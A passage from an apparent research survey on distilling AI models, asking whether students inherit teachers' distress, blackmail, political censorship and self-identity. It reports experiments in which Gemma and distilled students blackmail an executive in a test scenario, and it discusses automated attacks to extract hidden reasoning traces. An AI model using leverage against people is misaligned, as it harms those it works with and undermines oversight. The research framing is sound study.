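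1. Take 20,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and collect answers from Gemma-3-27b, an open Google model that is especially prone to distress. The answers ran to about 18 million tokens and cost about $3.
2. Have another model rate the negative emotion in each example from 0 to 10, and discard any that score 1 or more. This removed 1,011 examples and added somewhat to the cost.
3. Train Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the remaining answers with LoRA, for one epoch (a single pass through the data), at a learning rate of 0.0006. This cost about $30.
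4. Train a control student on answers from Llama-3.1-70B.
5. Run the *Gemma Needs Help* conversations with each model. A judge finds the most negative passage in each reply and rates it from 0 to 10, and the student's score is the average over all replies.

The Gemma-taught student scored 0.68 after filtering, which was higher than the control but well below Gemma. Most of its emotional replies received ratings of only 1 or 2. A stricter filter discarded every example that any of three judging passes had flagged. It removed nearly twice as many examples, but the score fell only to 0.63. The difference from the control remained when the researcher divided the scores by length, so it wasn't just a result of longer replies having more room for complaint.

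This seems to conflict with the Google result, where distress didn't depend on the teacher. The choice of teacher may explain the difference. The independent researcher picked Gemma-3-27b because it was among the most distressed models available, while the Google team used Gemini 3.1 Pro for all three traits. The Google team's student also started from a Gemini base that tended towards distress whatever it trained on, which would make a teacher's effect harder to detect.

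The researcher tested whether the Qwen student was distressed only because it had concluded that it was Gemma and was acting as it thought Gemma would. After removing every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma, DeepMind or related names, the researcher trained again. The new student no longer tended to identify itself as Gemma, but it was just as distressed. Qwen also can't have learned about Gemma's distress from *Gemma Needs Help*, which appeared after Qwen's release. So the student must have responded to something in the answers besides the name of their author.

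### Blackmail depends on the student

The researcher used the same 20,000 prompts for blackmail, this time with Gemma-4-31b as the teacher. In a version of the scenario where the AI's goal of serving American interests conflicts with the company's plans, Gemma blackmailed the executive nearly every time. The results differed greatly between students:

| Student | Blackmail before training | Blackmail after training |
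|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, a finished assistant | 4.7% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | – | 0–1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, a base model | 0% | 3.3% |

Nemotron's figure after training combines three runs, which ranged from 21% to 31%. Its rate rose about 22% of the way to Gemma's, measured from the untrained Nemotron rather than from a control student.

The Llama result of 3.3% is a single case out of 30, and it is almost worthless as evidence about the trait. In the first version of the test, the 3-billion-parameter student wrote up to 80 emails as various characters but never sent one as the AI it was meant to play. After the researcher simplified the task, 28 of the student's 60 responses still broke down into gibberish or stray formatting.

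Qwen's failure is harder to explain. Both students engaged with the scenario and used the email tool inconsistently, which counts against the idea that Nemotron did better because its assistant training may have improved its tool use. In one example, the Qwen student dismissed the emails about the affair as a personal matter. Nemotron sometimes considered using the affair as leverage even when it decided against blackmail. Nemotron is also much larger, which could matter for a trait that depends on noticing an opportunity. If the researcher had tested only Qwen, the results would have suggested that Gemma's blackmail doesn't transfer.

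The results for roleplay prompts matched Google's closely. These prompts made up 844 of the 20,000. Deleting them left Nemotron's blackmail rate at 26.2%. Replacing Gemma's answers to them with answers from Qwen3.5-9B, which blackmailed only 2% of the time, cut the rate to 8.7%. Changing 4% of the answers thus removed about four fifths of the increase.

The researcher could not study date confusion because it never appeared in tests of eight Gemma and Gemini 2.5 models and three newer Gemini models, each on 64 documents. Zero cases in 64 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.6%, so the trait may have been present but rare. A reader of the Google DeepMind post ran a quick comparison and did find date disbelief in two Gemma models, but not much more than in a Qwen model. Researchers should check that they can measure a trait in the teacher before they train a student.

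### False denials about China

The most striking result was on political censorship. The teacher was the assistant Qwen3.5-9B, and the test used 90 questions from Casademunt and colleagues (2026) on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs. For each question, a judge counted how many documented facts the model actively denied. Qwen denied about 44% of them.

Qwen's base model already showed a good deal of censorship, so the researcher used Llama-3.2-3B as the student. Before training on Qwen's answers, Llama denied about 1% of the facts. After training on Qwen's answers to the 20,000 general prompts, it denied about 35%, even though a filter had removed the examples it identified as sensitive in China, of which there were only four.

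The comparison with 1% probably exaggerates how much came from Qwen. Untrained Llama-3.2-3B is a base model, so it may deny few facts because it makes few clear claims. A small model that has learned to answer confidently could also deny some facts because it doesn't know them. The right comparison is a Llama student trained on an honest teacher's answers to the same 20,000 prompts. The source of any inherited censorship is also uncertain, since early follow-up work suggests it may come from answers about politics in general.

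The researcher also wrote 660 prompts about China and added them to the training data. The student denied 48% of the facts when trained with Qwen's answers to those prompts, and about 5% when trained with answers from Gemma-3-27b, which was more honest on these subjects. As with blackmail, adding a small number of relevant answers from a different teacher had a much larger effect than filtering.

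### A finance student that didn't inherit censorship

In July 2026, the San Francisco company CTGT reported the opposite result with a different teacher and student. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese open model, to teach finance to OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. In an example from Semafor, DeepSeek was asked about detention camps for Uyghurs and answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the student answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

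CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla (cgorlla), explained the test in a Hacker News post, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a question about China with a similar one about somewhere else. One pair, for example, covered the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four language models from different companies scored the answers on a 100-point scale, and their scores correlated closely (0.948) with human scores on a sample of 96.

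Unlike counting denials, this design separates special treatment of China from general caution. A model that is cautious about every famine or massacre would score about the same on both halves of a pair, so its caution wouldn't produce a gap. CTGT also ran the model weights itself after a hosting service blocked some prompts, so the service's filter couldn't be mistaken for a trait of the model.

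DeepSeek's gap on the main political pairs was 45 points, while every student's gap was within one point of its starting model's. CTGT sells distilled models to financial firms and other regulated businesses, so it has an interest in showing that distillation is safe. Semafor reports, however, that the models it sells don't use Chinese ones. CTGT released its prompts, scoring rules and code, so others can check the result. Semafor also notes that the study covers only one pairing of models and doesn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer.

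### Why the two results differ

The two studies trained their students so differently that their results don't really contradict each other. The figures for CTGT's training data come from a comment under cgorlla's post that quotes CTGT's write-up.

| | Llama student of Qwen | gpt-oss students of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 20,000 on many subjects | 220 for finance training |
| Training examples | About 20,000 complete answers | 176 on-policy examples and 181 completions |
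| Student at the start | Base model | Finished assistant |
| Measure | Share of documented facts denied | Difference between China and matched questions |
| Teacher's score | 44% | 45 points |
| Student's score | 35%, from 1% | Within 1 point of its starting model |

The amount of data alone could explain the difference. The Llama student was trained on more than fifty times as many examples as CTGT's students. When Dong and colleagues planted animal preferences in a teacher, the student rarely picked up the right preference even from 1,000 lists of numbers, although teacher and student had the same starting weights. A few hundred examples would be a weak test of inheritance even if they covered many subjects.

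They covered only finance, though, so several commenters thought the result was obvious. Cgorlla replied that most companies distil models for narrow tasks, so it is useful to measure what happens when they do. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it limits the conclusion to narrow training. Calculating bond prices reveals little about a teacher's attitude to authority or its willingness to discuss politics. Rosser and Lee's results support this, since coding data brought out several general habits but no refusals, which are one of the ways DeepSeek censors.

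The student's earlier training is a less convincing explanation. A base model has no settled way of answering questions about Tiananmen Square, so it may adopt the manner suggested by its teacher's other answers. Gpt-oss had already learned to answer such questions, and nothing in the finance problems would have trained it to answer differently. But assistant training doesn't prevent inheritance in general. Nemotron was already a finished assistant when it picked up blackmail from Gemma, and so were the students in Tang and Yen's experiments that learned from correct science answers to accept harm.

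CTGT's training method may also have limited what the student could pick up from the teacher. CTGT inserted a hint at the point where a model's reasoning went wrong, then trained on the next 100 tokens of the corrected continuation with the kind of penalty used in on-policy distillation. A student trained this way is trained on much less of the teacher's own writing than one that imitates complete answers. In Tang and Yen's experiments, on-policy training passed on less of the harm-accepting trait than training on text did.

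To separate these explanations, researchers could train three copies of gpt-oss on DeepSeek's answers: one on answers to the 20,000 general prompts, one on answers to a few hundred of those prompts, and one on answers to 20,000 finance problems. Each copy would need a control student trained on a less censored teacher's answers. cgorlla says CTGT plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Chinese student such as Qwen next. That would change the base model but leave the effects of breadth and quantity unknown, and because Qwen is already censored, anything it inherited would be harder to detect.

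## Students trained on GPT and Claude outputs

Most of the teacher models whose dispositions researchers have tried to pass on were open models, or closed models studied by their own developer. Outside researchers studying GPT or Claude can use only what the API returns, under the developer's terms, and they have far fewer results to draw on.

### What an outsider can collect

In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a November 2026 post, OpenAI says that users normally see final responses, summaries of the model's reasoning, and tool interactions, such as a search and its results. They don't see the reasoning trace. OpenAI points out that a trace can contain information that the answer leaves out, which makes it especially useful for training another model.

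Researchers should plan to do without the trace. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attempts to recover the trace from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

It is harder to tell why a model did something without its reasoning trace. When Google DeepMind investigated blackmail by Gemini, the most useful clue was that Gemini often treated the scenario as a puzzle in its reasoning. Someone who had only Gemini's emails would have missed this, and a student model trained on those emails would also have had to infer the motive.

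Summaries can also be misleading. If a researcher trains an open model to write GPT's reasoning summary and then its answer, the student will produce text that looks like a reasoning trace. It may write, "The user seems upset, so I'll agree." But it learned to write that from summaries of GPT's reasoning, and those summaries may have left out whatever made GPT agree. The sentence may not explain the student's own answer either.

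Tool calls are better evidence because they record what the teacher did. If Claude runs a test before editing a file, that step is in the record, and a student can learn to do the same.

### What the terms allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, and the clauses that do so don't mention research.

OpenAI's *Business terms* make two exceptions. Customers may train classifiers and embedding models, which sort or compare texts, if they don't distribute the models, and they may fine-tune OpenAI's own models. A researcher could use GPT's replies to train a private classifier that detects flattery, but neither exception covers an open chat model trained to imitate GPT. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement gives customers ownership of the outputs they receive, so the restriction comes from the contract rather than from a claim to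 own the text.

The consumer terms for ChatGPT are stricter about collection. OpenAI forbids users to extract output automatically or use it to develop competing models, and its *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same two rules. A script that saved thousands of replies from the ChatGPT website would break the first rule even if nobody trained a model on them.

Anthropic's *K12 terms*, which are for schools, forbid using its services to train competing AI models "except as expressly approved by Anthropic". ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes the same wording from Anthropic's Commercial Terms, along with a ban on helping anyone else train such models. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* exempt fine-tuning through its own service, but the customer doesn't get an open student model that way.

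Whether a student model trained for research breaks these rules depends on what counts as competing. A small model that a university trains to study flattery and never releases is hard to describe as a competitor to Claude. The case that it doesn't compete is weaker if the researchers publish the weights, because anyone can then use the model as a chatbot, or if they publish the replies it was trained on, because a rival could train on them too. But other researchers need the weights and data to check the results. Getting written permission is safest, although it gives the company some control over who studies its models and what they study.

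### How far the companies enforce them

For years, the risk to researchers seems to have been small. Interconnects says the ban on training competing models has "largely gone unenforced", and identifies only one prominent case of a company's accounts being restricted before the recent disputes with Chinese companies. It also says most startups and research groups have probably distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. Chi and colleagues openly published work that used GPT-5-Chat's replies.

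Enforcement increased sharply in 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over unauthorised distillation, and the pace rose significantly over the summer. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes a July case in which more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests aimed at hidden reasoning. It also reports that Anthropic described a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

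OpenAI recognised the 16,000 requests in the July case by what they were meant to extract. A research dataset of 20,000 replies is larger, but a researcher who asks everyday questions from a single account in their own name looks quite different. Research on deception or blackmail is more likely to attract attention because the prompts are unusual.

Researchers also can't count on keeping their test prompts private. Anthropic may retain inputs and outputs for models it designates as "Covered Models" and review them for safety, even if the customer has an agreement that would otherwise limit retention.

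### How protective measures could bias a student

Measures against copying can change what a researcher collects, and so what the student learns. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) describes several measures that OpenAI uses. OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning, while still explaining their answers to users with legitimate questions. Classifiers also check requests and outputs. When OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts involved.

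These measures can distort a student even though they withhold text rather than replace good answers with worse ones. Suppose a researcher sends GPT 20,000 prompts, 1,000 of which ask it to explain its thinking, and OpenAI's system refuses 300 of those 1,000. If the researcher keeps the refusals in the training data, the student may become less likely to explain its thinking. If the researcher deletes them, the student trains only on the requests that were answered, and may explain its thinking more readily than GPT does.

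It makes sense to keep the refusals in the training data only if they came from the model and not from a separate classifier, but an outsider may be unable to tell which produced them. Either way, such a student is weak evidence that GPT is generally secretive, because the refusals may serve only to protect its reasoning.

A provider could also alter the text itself. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) studied ways to rewrite a teacher's reasoning traces so that they are less useful as training data, or so that a student trained on them carries a watermark the owner can detect. The paper is an academic proposal and isn't evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic does this.

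If a provider did use such a method, the student could perform badly for reasons unrelated to its size or base model. That would also affect tests of disposition, since a student that can't follow a scenario or use an email tool will never commit blackmail. A watermark would be harder to spot because it would look like an inherited trait. A control student trained on data from another source wouldn't have the watermark, so the difference between the two students would seem to confirm that the trait came from the teacher's character.

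### Style, substance and hidden reasoning

Researchers began training open models on the outputs of closed ones soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of ChatGPT output. Human raters initially thought the students' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, the students closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered well. The students had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, which impressed raters who didn't check the facts.

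This was less discouraging for people who wanted to study ChatGPT's style than for those who wanted a cheap substitute for it. Gudibande and colleagues also found that their students produced less toxic text than the base models, and concluded that the students had inherited ChatGPT's safety norms. That may be true, but training on almost any polite assistant's answers might have had the same effect, and a comparison with the base model can't rule this out.

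The finding about capability is also partly out of date. Small models now learn some skills well from a closed teacher's worked solutions, as Llama-3.2-3B did with grade-school maths, though style still seems to be the easiest thing to copy.

OpenAI's November 2026 post describes an internal experiment on how much students gain from the teacher's hidden reasoning traces. The teacher worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained copies of the same pre-trained student, some with the exact reasoning traces and others with only what users normally see, and then tested their cyber capabilities.

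After supervised fine-tuning, the students trained on exact traces usually did better than those trained on visible content. OpenAI then trained the students further with reinforcement learning. According to OKDIARIO, the exact-trace student was then ahead only at the largest amount of computation tested, and the visible-content student was ahead with less. Asianet Newsable specifies that this was computation used while answering, so at this stage the exact traces helped only when the student could reason at length.

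OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of dangerous capabilities. It has an interest in this conclusion because it already hides its traces, but it also reported a result that partly counts against the conclusion. The experiment is mildly encouraging for researchers because a student trained only on visible content could match or beat one trained on the traces, at least in some conditions.

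The experiment didn't measure dispositions, and the results could be different for them. The trace may add little for a tendency to refuse or flatter, which is visible in the final answer, but a tendency to suspect that a scenario is a test may appear only in the trace. Researchers could study this with an open teacher that shows its reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1. They would train one student on its full traces and another on summaries and answers, then test both for dispositions instead of cybersecurity.

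### Students that call themselves Claude

An experiment published in July 2026 provides the clearest evidence that training on a closed model's ordinary replies can change how an open student describes its own identity. The researchers took 1,000 everyday questions from the public No Robots dataset and collected answers from GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They removed any example that mentioned a model, a developer or AI. They then used LoRA to fine-tune open models on each set of answers, and asked the students 22 questions about their identity, such as "who do you work for lol", eight times each.

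The dataset includes answers written by people, which made a good control. The table shows how often OLMo-3-32B, a base model, claimed to be GPT or Claude.

| Answers used for training | Claimed to be GPT | Claimed to be Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| Human | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 54.0% |

Training on human answers raised the rate at which OLMo claimed to be GPT by about 20 points, although GPT wrote none of those answers. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised it by 45 points, only 25 more than the human answers did. Without the human control, the researchers would have attributed the full 45 points to GPT-4o's answers.

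The control also changes which teacher appears to have the stronger influence. If each teacher always identifies itself correctly, the transfer share is about 0.51 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.46 for GPT-4o. Without the control, GPT-4o appears stronger because OLMo claimed to be GPT more often than it claimed to be Claude.

The researchers think the student picked up the identity by association. OLMo's pre-training data included a great deal of AI-generated text, some of it labelled as Claude's, and from this OLMo had learned that a speaker who writes in that style calls itself Claude. The identity can't have come from names in the later training data, since the researchers had removed them. Subliminal learning is also an unlikely explanation, because OLMo doesn't share starting weights with Claude.

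The researchers tested nine base models. After training on GPT-4o's answers, every model except Pythia, an older one, claimed to be GPT significantly more often. Only newer models came to call themselves Claude, and only Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 came to call themselves Gemini. The effect was stronger in models with more recent training data, which contained more text from chatbots.

Students also tended to name the wrong version. After one pass of training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, Qwen3.5-397B identified itself as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", an older model that more people have written about. This student produced nearly all the mentions of Claude 4 in the experiment, but it named that version in only 12 of its 115 claims to be Claude.

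This is a serious problem for anyone using a student to study a new model. When the teacher's style resembles that of older models, the student fills in the rest from its training data about those models. If this also happens with dispositions, a student of GPT-5.5 might refuse or flatter the way GPT-4 did, and the researcher would mistakenly attribute GPT-4's traits to GPT-5.5. Nobody has tested this, but checking each finding against the teacher would catch many such errors.

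Newer teachers generally had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 write less like the older GPT and Claude text that dominates the pre-training data, so students are less likely to recognise them. GPT-5.5 had little effect on OLMo. Contrary to the trend, Claude Sonnet 5 had about one point more effect on OLMo than Claude Sonnet 4, but that difference is far too small to mean anything.

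To test whether style was responsible, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Claude Sonnet 4's answers in caveman speech and remove the formatting. "Various Brazilian cities" became "Brazil have many cities." They then trained the three finished assistants that had responded most strongly to the original answers on the rewritten ones. The effect nearly disappeared in two of them. DeepSeek-V3.1 still claimed to be Claude 28 points more often than its control, compared with 66 points after training on the original answers, so it seems to have picked up something besides style.

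This test is persuasive but confounded, because the rewriting also drops details and makes GPT-4.1-mini a second teacher. Tang and Yen's paraphrasing tests also had the second-teacher problem. Rewriting the human answers the same way would have provided a matching control.

Results for the ten finished assistants varied widely. Nemotron models hardly changed, and the only change in gpt-oss was that it claimed to be GPT more often. The base versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B changed much more than their finished versions, probably because assistant training had already taught the finished versions an identity. The researchers ran each setup only once and didn't tune the learning rate, so small differences between models may be noise, though noise is a much less plausible explanation for a 50-point change.

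### Claude's name without Claude's opinions

The same researchers then checked whether a student that called itself Claude also expressed the same opinions as Claude. They used the assistant version of Qwen3.5-397B. It claimed to be Claude 0.6% of the time before training, 4.0% after training on human answers and 40.3% after training on Claude's. They asked it 20 sensitive questions about China, five times each, and a judge decided whether each answer asserted the Chinese government's position, criticised it, gave both sides or refused.

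Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o almost never asserted the government's position. The Qwen students asserted it significantly more often, whichever model's outputs they were trained on. The student trained on Claude's answers called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers to one question, while Claude Sonnet 4 called Taiwan's status "complex and contested".

This test made it hard for Claude's opinions to transfer. Qwen's developer had already trained it to answer such questions in a particular way, and training on 1,000 everyday questions was unlikely to change those answers. Neither obstacle applied to the Llama student that picked up Qwen's false denials about China. The result doesn't rule out that Claude's opinions can transfer, but it shows that a student's claim to be Claude is poor evidence that they have.

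The reverse can also happen. The Gemma-taught student mostly stopped identifying as Gemma but remained just as prone to distress. A teacher's name and its other dispositions can evidently each appear in a student without the other, so asking a student who it is can't replace testing for the disposition in question.

### Whether safety behaviour passes on

Developers often warn that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum makes this argument about frontier models' core capabilities, and OpenAI gives the example of a student that learns cyber skills and then helps with attacks the original would have refused. If the warning is right, open students would be especially poor proxies for studying the original models' refusals.

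A classifier that blocks dangerous requests is separate from the model, so a student trained on the model's outputs doesn't receive a copy of it. The student may not learn the model's own refusals either if its training data includes no requests that the model refuses. Someone who copies a model for its coding ability has no reason to collect refusals and may delete any that turn up.

But a researcher studying refusals would deliberately collect them. This worked when Rosser and Lee added refusal examples to Olmo's coding data. The developers' warning therefore applies to students trained for a different purpose, and is little evidence of what a student could inherit from well-chosen replies.

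To settle the question for GPT or Claude, researchers would need to run the same tests of refusal, flattery or deception on the closed model, its student and a control student. The experiments with closed teachers come close but don't fully do this. Draganov and colleagues told GPT-4.1 which attitude to adopt, and Google's team started from Gemini's own base model. The July 2026 experiment had a proper control but tested only identity and one group of political questions.

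### A coding agent trained on Claude's work

A coding agent's tool calls show how it works as well as what it answers. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open model made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on records of Claude fixing software bugs. Both ran in SWE-agent, a scaffold that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results. The comparison covered 284 of Claude's runs and 498 of the student's on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public software projects.

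Oderinwale reduced each run to a sequence of actions, such as searching, reading a file, editing or running a test, and grouped sequences that often occurred together. The student used every type of action that Claude used. To compare how often they used each type, she calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two agents use actions in identical proportions and 1 when they have no actions in common.

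| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its student | 0.250 |
| Different generations of the same model family | 0.518 |
| The same model in two different scaffolds | 0.533 |

By this measure, the student and Claude 3.7 worked more alike than different generations within a model family did. The scaffold also has a large effect, so a researcher who ran a teacher and student in different scaffolds could easily miss a real resemblance.

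Claude 3.7 and its student also shared their most distinctive habit, which was creating a file and then immediately running a test. This match is weaker evidence of inheritance than it seems, because GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus also shared their most distinctive habit, creating a file and then editing it, evidently without one having learned it from the other.

The student's actions were less varied than Claude's. Their entropy, a measure of unpredictability, was 0.41 bits lower, which is equivalent to choosing among about a quarter fewer equally likely actions. If students tend to concentrate on a teacher's common actions, they would be worst at reproducing the rare ones.

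More detailed comparisons showed less resemblance. Oderinwale uses tool signatures to compare how agents use their tools. The student's successful runs contained only 20.4% of Claude's signatures, and its failed runs contained 19.3%. She suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure may help a student succeed, but a difference of 1.1 percentage points is very weak support for that. The student was also one of the two easiest agents for a trained classifier to identify by their habits, so it hadn't become a close copy of Claude.

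The main weakness of Oderinwale's study is that its ten agents didn't include a suitable control, such as the original Qwen2.5-32B in the same scaffold or a copy trained on another model's runs. Training on almost any competent agent's work in SWE-agent might have produced some of the same habits. A copy of Qwen2.5-32B trained on GPT's runs would show how much of the resemblance is specific to Claude.

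## What released models show

Researchers who can't afford to train a student, or whose provider forbids it, may prefer to study an open model that someone else has trained. To learn about the teacher from it, they need to know which model was the teacher and what the student was like before it was trained on the teacher's outputs. DeepSeek has disclosed both for the distilled versions of its R1 model, but outsiders have to guess for most other released models.

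### Open models from the same developer

Google develops the open Gemma models alongside Gemini, and OpenAI develops gpt-oss alongside GPT. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, so an open model may well have learned from a closed model by the same developer. But it could also have learned from a model that no outsider has queried. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the Olmo developer Nathan Lambert, frontier labs keep some models for internal use and generate training data with them.

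Gemma clearly shares two of the three Gemini traits that Google DeepMind studied, distress and a readiness to blackmail. Unlike blackmail, distress didn't depend on the teacher's answers in Google's experiments, so Gemma could have become prone to it without learning it from Gemini, perhaps because Google pre-trained both models on similar text. Gemma may still be reasonable for studying either trait, but researchers would have to test Gemini as well to find out which traits the two models share.

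There is less evidence about gpt-oss. It called itself GPT more often after it was fine-tuned on other models' answers, but we can infer little from that about its other dispositions.

### DeepSeek R1 and its distilled versions

R1 is a better test because anyone can download the teacher, the students and the models the students started from. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to distil R1 into four Qwen models and two Llama models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes the method as plain fine-tuning on text that R1 generated, which is also the main method open to someone distilling a closed model.

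When asked about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, R1 often skips its usual reasoning and either refuses or recites the Chinese government's position. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored in one of these ways. They excluded any prompt that GPT-4o, o3-mini-high or Llama-3-8B flagged as unsafe, so that ordinary safety refusals wouldn't count. The six distilled models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the prompts.

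Taken alone, this would mean that almost none of the trait had passed on. But two other studies found plenty of it. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) tested three of the Qwen students on 1,455 prompts that the Chinese Communist Party would probably find objectionable, and on 513 openly harmful requests:

| Distilled model | Harmful requests refused | Sensitive prompts refused | Sensitive prompts answered without reasoning |
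|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 6.6% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 23.0% | 32.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 25.7% | 43.6% | 74.8% |

The last column includes refusals. Between 33% and 44% of the sensitive prompts got a reply with neither reasoning nor a refusal, and these replies often matched the government's position.

The choice of prompts explains some of the disagreement. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing public set of China-related prompts and found that o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model, also refused about 83% of them, because many were harmful requests with a Chinese setting. But general caution can't fully explain the students' refusals, since all three refused the sensitive prompts more often than the openly harmful ones. They also skipped their reasoning in nearly every refusal of a sensitive prompt, as R1 does, but in fewer than a fifth of their refusals of harmful prompts.

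The format of the prompt may matter more. DeepSeek recommends starting a model's output with the marker that opens its reasoning, followed by a line break, to make sure it reasons. *Steering the CensorShip* supplied the marker without the line break, which left the students free to skip the reasoning. Naseh and colleagues found that making R1 reason removes most of its censorship. When they started its reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", repeated if necessary, R1 answered 97.86% of the prompts it had censored. If they also followed DeepSeek's recommendation when testing the students, they would have suppressed the censorship they were trying to measure. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to check by running one student on both sets of prompts, with and without the line break.

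Some of the Qwen students' censorship may also have come from Qwen. The sensitive prompts from one of the two sources had been selected because an earlier Qwen assistant refused them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found an internal feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both Qwen3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model, so a Qwen student could have had the trait without getting it from R1.

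The Llama students are less open to this objection. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama student with the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B. They had each model list topics it might refuse, then tested whether it refused requests about them. The student refused requests about topics such as Tibet, human rights and Covid-19, but they found no such refusals in the ordinary Llama. Naseh and colleagues had measured the same student's censorship rate at 0.15%, the lowest of the six.

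This comparison is the best evidence that R1's censorship passed to models trained on its outputs, though a control trained on another model's reasoning would make the evidence stronger. Rager and colleagues didn't put the same requests to the full R1, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the censorship passed on.

Even R1's own rate depends heavily on the test. Naseh and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each of 96 sensitive categories, and R1 censored more than 90% of the questions in 86 of the categories. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics. Like Naseh and colleagues, they took the topics from an archive of articles censored in China. R1's API returned an error or nothing for 12 topics, and for another 72 the answer contained none of the topic's keywords, for a total of about 13%. Naseh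 and colleagues would count a recital of the government's position as censorship, but Qiu and colleagues usually wouldn't, because it would usually mention the topic. Dividing a student's rate from one of these studies by R1's rate from the other would therefore be meaningless.

A closely related model can also be a poor substitute. DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of the 10,030 prompts. Naseh and colleagues had kept only prompts that R1 censored, which exaggerates the difference, but a researcher who studied V3 in place of R1 would still have badly underestimated R1's censorship.

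The numerical precision of the downloaded file can also affect which topics a model refuses. Perplexity, an AI search company, further trained the Llama student to remove its censorship and released the result. Rager and colleagues found that an 8-bit copy of this model, which stores the weights more coarsely to save memory, refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision version answered.

### How few examples it takes

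Naseh and colleagues also distilled a model themselves, and their experiment helps explain how models trained on R1's outputs could have picked up a political trait from data meant to teach reasoning. They added a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture for five epochs. They then asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan.

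With 10 censored examples, the student censored 82% of its answers, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. Replacing the 10 party-line answers with a fixed refusal raised the rate from 82% to 98.5%, probably because one repeated sentence is easy to learn. Censorship also spread to other China-related subjects. Scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the censorship.

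Thirty examples made up about 3% of the data, similar to the share of roleplay answers that determined how often Nemotron committed blackmail. A released student may lack one of its teacher's traits only because the developer left out a few relevant answers. Without the training data, a researcher can't tell whether that happened.

### The accusations of 2026

For someone interested in GPT or Claude, the most tempting proxies are the strong open models that American companies accuse competitors of training on their outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

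| Company | Exchanges | What the company was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against checklists, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek and others had been distilling its models. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's claims when CNN reported them (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

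More accusations followed. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, which makes Qwen, of the largest known distillation campaign against it, according to a Reuters report recounted in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). On September 8, three US agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

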